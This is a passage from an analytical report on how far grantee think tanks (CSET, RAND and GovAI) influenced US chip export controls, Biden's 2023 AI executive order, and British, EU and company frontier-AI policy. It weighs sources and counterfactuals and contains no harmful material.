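The closest matches concern chipmaking tools, but much of that policy was already in place. Khan noted in 2019 that the United States and its partners already controlled exports of lithography machines for 45 nm and below, although officials often granted licences. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese technology company, on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In 2020 it extended the Huawei controls to chips made abroad with American technology,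 under the foreign direct product rule. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. CSET mainly added a proposal to refuse tools to a whole class of Chinese factories, whereas earlier policy had mostly targeted individual companies.

The treatment of foreign-owned factories is a more distinctive match. Khan suggested sparing factories in China that belonged to American and allied firms, and the rule made a similar distinction. Khan also argued in January 2021 that the Dutch and Japanese would be readier to restrict their tools if the United States put "skin in the game" by controlling its own. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why Washington had moved before its allies. The phrase is common in Washington, so he might easily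 have used it without having read Khan. The shared reasoning is slightly better evidence of influence, but an experienced negotiator could have reached it independently.

The rule's restrictions on AI chips went well beyond what the papers proposed. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that America would not sell these chips to China at all. Khan had warned that broad controls on chips could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry, which depended heavily on Chinese customers. He also noted that private Chinese spending on foreign chips far exceeded the roughly $15 billion a year that Beijing gave its own chip industry. But he described the foreign direct product rule as the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips if the need arose. Officials may have taken that method from him, but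 his papers did not recommend a general ban.

### Who else wanted the controls

One rival explanation is that Biden's officials simply extended what Trump's had started. Chris McGuire, who led research at NSCAI and then joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China that the commission's analysts had realised there was a chokepoint, and that the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to exploit it. CSIS's congressional testimony *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* also dates key parts of the strategy to Trump's first term. CSET can hardly have caused the Dutch decision on EUV, because Khan's first paper appeared only in December of the same year.

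NSCAI is a different kind of rival to CSET, because it made almost the same proposal. In its 2021 report to Congress, NSCAI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse licences by default for advanced chipmaking tools, including immersion machines. The threshold was 16 nm, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. That is as close to the rule's threshold as anything in CSET's papers, which left the choice of threshold open. Like CSET, the commission favoured only targeted controls on AI chips. Six months before the rule appeared, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, claimed success in getting its recommendations adopted, in a text published by the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

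But Matheny was running CSET while he served as a commissioner, and Khan published his list of options before the commission's final report, so CSET may deserve credit for some of the commission's influence. Drafts of the commission's chapter on semiconductors could show whether its staff took the proposal from Khan, reached it separately, or gave it to him.

Biden and Sullivan may also have wanted such a policy regardless of who advised them. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden wanted the chip controls kept narrow, but that he told his team to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition with China more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of his China policy, describes the administration's technology measures as building on earlier efforts and making them more systematic. It acknowledges that some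 interviewees may have exaggerated their own roles. The instructions given during the transition also suggest that somebody senior wanted controls on tools before most of the CSET group had arrived. That person may have got the idea from CSET's 2019 and 2020 papers, which a memo from the transition might confirm or rule out.

Other researchers were working on the subject too. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020), a report on export controls for chipmaking tools, described a long-running debate about whether selling them to China endangered American security. Khan and his colleagues added unusually detailed analysis to this existing debate.

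### The people who changed jobs

Chhabra became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. Matheny took senior posts at the council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that March. He left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule came out. Khan was still a CSET research fellow when he testified in March 2021. The Wire China reports that he and Buchanan had joined the administration by the end of that year.

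These moves are much better evidence of access than the papers. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra had known exactly what he was doing from the day he arrived, and that the team stretched existing law as far as it would go. According to the same article, Khan helped design the controls. But the grant to CSET deserves credit for what they did in office only if, without it, they would have stayed out of government or known less when they got there.

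Matheny and Buchanan were established experts before the 2019 grant. When Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's references, it found that defence and intelligence leaders considered him credible and well informed. Chhabra had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff. All three could plausibly have reached the White House from other jobs. Khan is the most likely to have needed CSET to get there, because he made his name in this field with the papers he wrote at CSET.

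The administration may also have hired these people because it already wanted chip controls and they knew how to write them. In that case, the appointments were as much a result of the policy as a cause of it. CSET could still have made a difference by having specialists available and the supply chain already mapped.

Events in 2025 suggest that such specialists matter. The second Trump administration closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. Approvals became very slow, and many expected proposals did not appear. One former official compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime without physicists. The loss of specialists may not be the only cause, because Trump was also holding back new controls while he negotiated over trade.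 These events also do not show that the specialists had to come from CSET, since McGuire, for example, came from the commission.

### Existence, timing and content

The least plausible claim about CSET's influence is that there would have been no controls without it. Trump's officials had already used the main legal powers, NSCAI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking tools, and Biden and Sullivan wanted to compete harder with China. Some restriction on those tools was likely under Biden even without CSET. The ban on AI chips is harder to judge because neither CSET nor NSCAI had recommended one so broad. It may have depended on a few people inside the White House. Khan and Chhabra are obvious candidates, but the public accounts do not establish who first proposed it.

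It is more plausible that expert staff helped the controls come out sooner. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021 Sullivan spoke of the plan to use the foreign direct product rule against China, and asked why the United States should not do the same to Russia. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Talks with the Dutch and Japanese were going slowly, while Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to start full production of its H100. In August the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises that made U.S. officials more anxious to act. Estevez said afterwards that the rule was ready, so they decided to use it. With less expert staff, the rule might well not have been ready, and even a few months' delay would have given Chinese companies time to buy H100s.

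CSET's claim to have influenced the content of the controls is the strongest of the three, provided that it is limited to tools. Khan's papers contain the default refusal, a similar threshold and the separate treatment of foreign-owned factories, and he later helped to design the rule. NSCAI could have supplied the default refusal and the threshold without him. None of the officials quoted by The Wire China says that a CSET paper changed his or her mind. The evidence supports the conclusion that CSET contributed to the rule and probably affected its details, but not that it caused the controls.

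### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Even if CSET had caused the whole rule, the value of its influence would depend on what the rule achieved. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and officials did not ban them until October 2023. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the controls began. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

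Smugglers also supplied chips to China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes three men charged in Singapore in a case involving $390 million worth of servers, which contained banned Nvidia chips and were sent on to Malaysia.

The controls probably had some effect despite these leaks. The CSIS testimony argues that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China, and cites two senior executives at Chinese AI firms on their lack of access to advanced chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Huawei was still making only a fraction of what the American-led industry produced, and Chinese labs lacked the computing power to serve their models to users worldwide. So the controls probably did more to limit how much AI China could run than to stop its best labs from training good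 models. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought in a free market.

The controls on chipmaking tools worked less well. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that China spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* reports that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024. The Dutch and Japanese had agreed in January 2023 to join the controls, but their rules remained looser than America's. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Congress that America's controls on its own toolmakers were sound and that the main failure was not getting allies to match them. Ball (2025) called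 immersion lithography perhaps the best example.

CSET's credit is harder to judge because the rule's largest gap was the immersion machines, which Khan had ranked among the first things to control, and its most effective part was probably the ban on AI chips, which went further than his papers had advised. China could not buy EUV machines even before CSET published anything on how to control them, and it still cannot. Following Khan's advice to act only with allies might have closed the immersion gap, but waiting for them would have let more AI chips reach China.

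Critics think the controls will undermine their own goals. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) accepts keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems, but argues that banning weaker ones such as Nvidia's H20 speeds up China's effort to supply itself and deprives American firms of money for research. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on CoCom, the Cold War system that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

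The policy has changed repeatedly since 2022. Biden's officials tightened it in October 2023 and December 2024, and in their last days in office they issued a "diffusion" rule covering AI chip sales worldwide. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025. His administration banned sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the ban in August 2025 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December, Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100 that the original rule had blocked. By June 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) was describing a technology détente, which it attributed to American alarm at China's restrictions on rare earths. An estimate of the original rule's benefits should therefore count roughly three years of strict controls on AI chips and treat any later benefits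 as doubtful.

### Why people worried about AI risk disagree

Open Philanthropy thought the pursuit of technological superiority was dangerous and had hoped that CSET would temper officials' focus on it. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as advanced chips. On its face, the policy that CSET's former staff helped to write served that goal.

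Supporters of the controls can answer that if Chinese labs are far behind, American companies can spend longer testing a dangerous system without losing the race, and fewer organisations will be able to build one at all. Chips are also among the few ingredients of AI that governments can count and withhold. Khan's 2021 passage on AI governance relied on this when it proposed controls on developers whose carelessness might start a race to the bottom on safety.

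Opponents doubt that anyone will use the lead to be more cautious. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a government committed to the largest possible lead has little reason to slow them down. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, and once it has one, the United States can no longer use chips as leverage. CNAS (2023) made a version of this argument three months after the rule, urging Washington to keep China dependent on American technology so that the United States could cut off supplies when necessary. Khan and Flynn took much the same position in 2020.

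They also disagree about whether the controls make an agreement on AI safety less likely. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the dispute has made technology a central part of the rivalry. Yet in November 2024, two years after the controls began, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The controls evidently did not rule out every agreement. But this one did not require either side to slow its AI development, so it is weak evidence about whether they could agree to do that.

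People disagree about whether an American lead gives more time to make AI safe or mainly speeds up the race, and better data on chip sales would not resolve this dispute. Each month of Chinese delay is a benefit of the rule on the first view and a harm on the second, so people who hold the second view will judge the grant more harshly the more influence CSET had.

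## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Jason Matheny left the White House in mid-2022 to run RAND. By the autumn of 2023, RAND staff were helping the White House write an executive order on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October. The order covered many subjects, including visas and deepfakes, but section 4, on safety and security, came closest to what people worried about an AI catastrophe wanted. It required companies training the most powerful models to report their work and their safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to promote checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to build a virus.

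Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which had by then received money from Open Philanthropy, had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, set out the main evidence in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Days before the order was signed, Matheny had said at RAND that the organisation was helping the White House draft it. According to Politico, a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mostly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

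Everyone quoted had a reason to slant their account. Matheny was talking to his own staff, and leaders like to tell staff that their work matters. Two months later, RAND had a reason to play down the same work, because it depends on a reputation for neutrality. Cruz wanted to show that outside money had captured the White House. But even in its modest account, RAND concedes that its staff proposed some of what went into the order, which is more direct evidence of influence than anyone has produced for CSET's papers and the chip controls. RAND contributed to the order, but it is much harder to say what would have been missing without it.

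### Six proposals and section 4

RAND's drafts are not public, but *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) is a close substitute. It gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September 2023, 41 days before the order was signed. Jeff Alstott was the senior information scientist in Politico's story. Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations, but the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supports only part of that claim.

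Both documents measure AI models by the number of computing operations used to train them, and both set the threshold at 10²⁶.

| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order | Possible earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report and secure large computing clusters, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | CSET's 2021 paper on chips; a 2021 order on foreign cloud customers |
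| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Developers report their security measures, above 10²⁶ operations | Company commitments of July 2023 |
| Have independent assessors test these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests | Company commitments of July 2023 |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None needed |
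| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it identify their customers | Standard methods for screening customers | Existing government guidance |
| Require screening of DNA orders above a set length | Encourage screening, and make federally funded researchers buy from firms that do it | Existing government guidance |

The order mostly required companies to report what they were doing rather than take the steps Alstott had proposed. For example, he wanted them to guard their models, but the order only made them describe their precautions. He also proposed independent assessments, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested that the least safe models could be held until their makers fixed them, but Section 4 gave nobody the power to do that. If RAND's private drafts resembled Alstott's testimony, the White House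 weakened or dropped a good part of them.

The most striking match is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, but it is weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared number usually is, because there were few numbers to choose from. Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times more than any existing system had used, so anyone who wanted a round number that would catch only future models might have picked it. The figures for computing clusters differ. Alstott's example of a large cluster was one with more than 10,000 advanced chips. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 10,000 of them perform about 10¹⁹. The order set its threshold at 10²⁰, ten times higher. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

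The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. That number is not in the testimony. A RAND draft from the summer of 2023 that included it would be far better evidence of influence than anything now public.

The date of the testimony also does not establish who had the ideas first. The White House had announced on 21 July, two months before Alstott spoke, that it was developing an order. Alstott had worked at the White House, in the science office and at the National Security Council. He may have been telling senators what RAND had already proposed to the drafters, or what he had learned from them. Only dated drafts can settle this, and they will be slow to appear. Freedom-of-information law does not cover RAND's files, and presidential records generally stay closed to such requests for five years after a president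 leaves office.

### An order was already coming

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new AI systems could do. Levy, in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, traces the executive order to that period and to the shock of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Biden told his staff they could not move "at a normal government pace", according to his chief of staff, Jeff Zients (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2023). The Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did the president's council of science advisers.

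By July the White House had promises from seven companies, which MeriTalk listed as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the fact sheet announcing them, reproduced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised an executive order. RAND could have caused the order to exist only if its advice came before then and persuaded a president who was already telling his staff to hurry, and no public evidence suggests that it did either.

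Others have also been credited with shaping the order. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* names Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, as the leader of the work on both the commitments and the order, though the piece was announcing his new job. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr 2023) reports, citing Barack Obama's aides, that the former president helped too, by pressing company leaders and consulting researchers. It also reports that the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security took the lead on proposals about national security, where RAND's influence was supposedly strongest. All of these people may have contributed, but they can't all have been indispensable.

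However, the White House staff also had some connection to the grants. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. He was still a White House adviser on AI in 2023. If RAND had offered no advice, he could have supplied some of the same ideas, which lowers the counterfactual impact of the RAND gifts. But Open Philanthropy had created CSET, so the order may still have depended on the donor's programme as a whole.

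### Which clauses would have been in it

Even if the order was certain to be issued, its contents could have been different. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of an order without RAND at 98 per cent, and the chance that such an order would have included a given clause at 60 per cent. The chance of getting that clause without RAND is then about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that the clause depended on RAND. If the second estimate is 90 per cent instead, the chance that the clause depended on RAND falls to 12 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how likely an order without RAND was to include the clause, and that differs from clause to clause.

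Of the order's provisions, the duty to report safety tests probably depended least on RAND. The companies had already agreed in July to internal and external testing of their models for dangerous abilities, and WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the White House naming biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant risks. Officials needed a legal power to make companies report the results, and they used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War law that lets presidents secure what the country needs for its defence. Any White House could have used the Act, and Alstott's testimony does not mention it. The Act may also explain why the order required so many reports, since demanding information from companies under an old defence law is easier to justify than licensing their software.

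The cloud clauses also had a precedent. They extended an order about foreign hackers who rent American computing power, which Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that he was adding record-keeping and reporting requirements to deal with the same emergency. RAND may have suggested covering AI training, but someone at Commerce could have thought of that while updating the older rules.

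RAND has a better claim to credit for the computing thresholds and the duty to report large clusters, neither of which was in the July commitments. Public alarm does not explain them well. Biden was reportedly alarmed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech, but Fortune links those fears to the order's rules on labelling AI-generated content. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a murderous AI, but that does not explain how the order came to define a reportable data centre. Somebody with technical knowledge wrote those clauses, and RAND's staff were among the few people known to be supplying text. The main reason for doubt is that people outside RAND also had the idea of monitoring the computing power behind advanced AI. Saif Khan at CSET had proposed tracking sales of AI chips in January 2021, when Matheny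 was in charge there, and Buchanan would have known the argument.

RAND's influence on the order's DNA screening provisions is harder to judge. Biosecurity specialists had pressed for screening for years, and the order directed officials to draw on the government's existing guidance. Two of Alstott's six proposals concerned DNA screening, and the order covered both of his themes, checking the customer and checking the sequence. But his testimony did not include the order's strongest screening measure, a rule that researchers with federal grants must buy from firms that screen. RAND may well have helped to get DNA screening into an order about AI, but the testimony alone is weak evidence of that.

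Even where a clause depended on RAND, it may not have depended on the grants, because RAND also manages four research centres that federal agencies pay for. Matheny was already RAND's president when Open Philanthropy made its first gift in April 2023, and former colleagues at the White House could have called him or Alstott without it. The April gift could have paid for staff time on the drafting, but the second gift came in October, the month of the signing, too late to pay for much of that work. RAND's internal accounts for that summer would show whether Alstott's team charged the work to the gift, a government contract or RAND's own funds.

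### Fifteen months in force

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office (Fortune, 2025). It had been in force for just under 15 months. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies, so the reporting requirement lasted about a year at most.

An evaluator writing in November 2023 could easily have counted a decade of benefits from the order, although the risk of repeal was publicly known. A RAND paper from April 2024, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee letter, warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. If the order had an even chance of surviving the January 2025 inauguration, and would then have lasted another four years, its expected life at signing was 39 months, halfway between 15 and 63. An evaluator should use that figure to judge whether RAND's staff spent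 their time well, but use the actual 15 months, plus whatever outlived the order, to judge what the work achieved.

Repeal affects continuing duties more than finished work. The reporting duty ended with the order because Commerce had not completed the permanent version it proposed in September 2024. The 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the order used. If RAND supplied the number, this may be its most lasting contribution to the order's text, although California's legislators could have found another threshold. DNA screening also survived as an aim, since Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework that Biden's science office had produced under the order.

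The largest surviving result of the order is the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced two days after the signing. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that the order had made responsible for guidance on testing. Trump's officials kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, along with $55 million for NIST's other AI research and measurement, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and other leading companies have since joined them, according to the James Madison Institute. Alstott's six proposals did not include a government testing institute. The independent assessments he proposed would have needed a body of this kind, so RAND may have strengthened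 the case for one, but there is no public evidence that it did more.

### What Trump's officials did in 2026

The order's repeal allows a rough second test of RAND's influence. The new administration had little sympathy for effective altruism and, as Axios' *AI+ Government* put it, made opposition to AI regulation a cornerstone of its agenda. If it later adopted similar policies on its own, the Biden administration would probably have done so without RAND.

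In May 2026 Fortune reported that the Trump administration was embracing oversight it had once rejected, because of national security worries after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of effective altruists, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against a planned executive order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described how they won a delay even though much of Trump's base favoured regulation.

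Trump signed a version in June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Biden's order had asked for records and test results rather than the models themselves. Trump's order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but that same month Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and noted in October that the framework was still unpublished.

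In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a nonbinding accord with the president. In early December, his AI task force gave them until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

On one reading, governments adopt these policies whenever AI frightens them, as ChatGPT did in 2023 and Mythos did in 2026, regardless of who advises them. RAND had no obvious influence on the officials behind the 2026 measures. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives a leading role to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom Amazon had contacted with concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. The published text of the June order also focuses more on hacking and critical infrastructure than on pandemics, as one would expect if the officials were reacting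 to events.

The other reading is that officials could move quickly because of earlier work. By 2026 CAISI had two years of experience testing models, and the companies were used to handing them over. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found that Trump's order largely extended existing industry practice to more federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Without the 2023 commitments and the testing institute, the same alarm might have led to a slower or cruder response.

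Both readings can be true, since fear can explain why the government acted and earlier work can explain what it did. The second reading adds only a little to the case that RAND changed policy, because the most useful groundwork was the testing institute and the companies' habits, and RAND's link to those is the weakest part of that case. Events in 2026 also don't show what the government would have done without the grants, because the donor was still funding AI policy work in Washington, including a September 2025 grant to RAND for methods of testing dangerous capabilities. Some of that advice may have reached Trump's officials, who would have had good political reasons not to mention it.

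The events of 2026 are therefore fair evidence that some order would have come in 2023 anyway, which was hardly in doubt, but poor evidence about what its clauses would have been. They also show that a policy's resemblance to a proposal is weak evidence of the proposer's influence. In 2023 Alstott had asked for independent assessment of frontier models and a way to hold back unsafe ones. Biden's White House had RAND's help with the drafting but put neither in section 4. Trump's White House obtained a promise of outside auditors and forced a company to withdraw two models. Anyone who measured influence by matching policies to proposals would have to conclude that, on this point, RAND influenced Trump more than Biden.

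## GovAI and policy in Britain, the European Union and AI companies

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold for regulating AI models two months before RAND's Jeff Alstott gave senators the same figure. The paper's lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. The officials who drafted Biden's executive order could have taken the number from RAND, from the paper, or from the OpenAI staff who helped to write it.

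The influence of research centres is often hard to trace, because they produce ideas and trained people rather than campaigns for particular bills. Officials may use an idea years after they first read it, and they seldom say where they found it. Once an idea is common, most people who use it have never seen the original. A trainee may need ten years to reach a job with any power. Evaluators will therefore underestimate a research centre's influence if they count only prompt, cited effects, and overestimate it if they count every policy that resembles the centre's work.

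There is fairly strong evidence that GovAI relied on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy lists grants for the work of GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and a grant for GovAI itself in 2020. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder and says GovAI expected a new commitment to cover most of its costs for two years. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. GovAI had other donors, but it would probably have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy.

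### The idea of regulating "frontier" models

Before 2023, most proposals for regulating AI concerned its uses, such as hiring or policing. Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulating uses would not be enough for the most capable general models. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning. Developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is on sale. Models also spread quickly, because companies release them openly, rivals reproduce them and others may steal them.

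The paper therefore called on governments to oversee how companies develop these models as well as how people use them. Regulators would help set safety standards, make developers report what they were building, and enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check them, use the results to decide whether and how to release each model, and repeat the assessment when new information appeared.

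GovAI can claim only part of this work. Four of the 24 authors gave it as an affiliation, while seven gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Three of the six lead authors were company staff. OpenAI also put the paper on its website, according to Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term. Without GovAI, OpenAI's policy staff might well have written something similar. Readers would probably have treated a paper by OpenAI alone as lobbying, so GovAI's main contribution may have been to make the argument more credible. The authors warned that rules based on companies' expertise could favour the companies.

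The phrase "frontier AI" was in use before the July paper. The blog Making Science Public found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant advanced research. Jack Stilgoe, a British academic who thought the government had let industry set its agenda, said OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who later joined GovAI's board, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper. The blog found no earlier definition either.

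The British government borrowed GovAI's wording, but this does not show that GovAI changed what the government did. On 10 July 2023, a post on GovAI's blog defined frontier models as those that could have abilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". On 7 September, the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's definition, quoted in UKTN (2023), repeats 20 consecutive words of GovAI's.

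By October the government had replaced the borrowed definition with another, which appears in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The new definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and does not mention danger. It is closer to the wording that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had used in late July to launch their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But the GovAI paper had also mentioned a definition of this kind, which some of its authors preferred, so even this change is not clear evidence that the government drew on one source rather than the other.

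The 2023 paper's proposals spread less widely than its vocabulary. Neither Britain nor the EU set up a licensing system for these models, and Biden's order mainly required reports. California's 2025 law also uses the word "frontier", but its threshold may have come from Biden's order. By 2024 similar requirements were appearing in so many places that resemblance alone could no longer show who influenced whom. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later GovAI paper, cites the 2023 paper alongside British guidance, the EU's AI Act and Biden's order.

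Even if GovAI spread the idea, people disagree about whether that was a benefit. Supporters like that it leaves most AI companies alone and focuses on a handful of models. Critics think it turns attention from present harms, such as biased policing software, to speculative ones, and that it could concentrate power in the few companies able to comply.

### Company safety frameworks

The paper proposed that the risks a developer found when testing a model should determine whether and how it released the model. A model with no severe risks could go on sale without special limits, a riskier one would need safeguards, and the developer would not release a model whose risks it couldn't control. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies built on a similar principle later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft,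 Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to write and follow such policies.

The timing is consistent with GovAI having influenced the companies, but they had already begun to work this way. According to the paper, OpenAI had used a similar approach to risk for GPT-4, and two leading developers already let outsiders examine their models. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. GovAI had surveyed 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 98 per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model. GovAI helped to record and organise a consensus that already existed among specialists. Its influence on the first frameworks is hard to separate from that of the company staff who co-wrote the paper.

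GovAI has a better claim to have influenced how companies revised the frameworks. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers commented on some companies' frameworks after Seoul and designed a rubric for grading them. In November 2024 it held a conference on the subject with the British government's AI institute, which about 100 people attended. But GovAI does not say in the report which companies took its advice or what they changed. A company could settle this by sharing its drafts from before and after GovAI's comments.

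The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that much of GovAI's work on them in 2026 will probably be about how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

GovAI's closest ties to a government are in Britain. GovAI says that in 2023 it advised British officials extensively, wrote them memos and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Anderljung had also worked on secondment at the Cabinet Office. It is therefore plausible that GovAI's people and research shaped the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute that grew out of it.

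*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the most detailed history of these events, is by GovAI's own staff. It says the British government at first wanted growth more than regulation. In March 2023 the government said that rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT would be premature. It then announced £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to build British capability and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

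Over the next few months, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the risks. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed the danger AI posed to human survival and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the summit, and the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter, in charge of the taskforce and shifted its focus to safety.

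The frontier paper appeared in July, too late to have caused any of this. GovAI's earlier advice might have played a part, but its memos are not public and its report does not give their dates. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim credit for GovAI, although they had more reason than most to do so. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018.

The closest thing to an insider's account is Hogarth's progress report of September 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). He wrote that when he arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited that researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with materially influencing many of Britain's AI safety efforts. He also named outside partners, including ARC Evals,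 Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Alstott's team at RAND.

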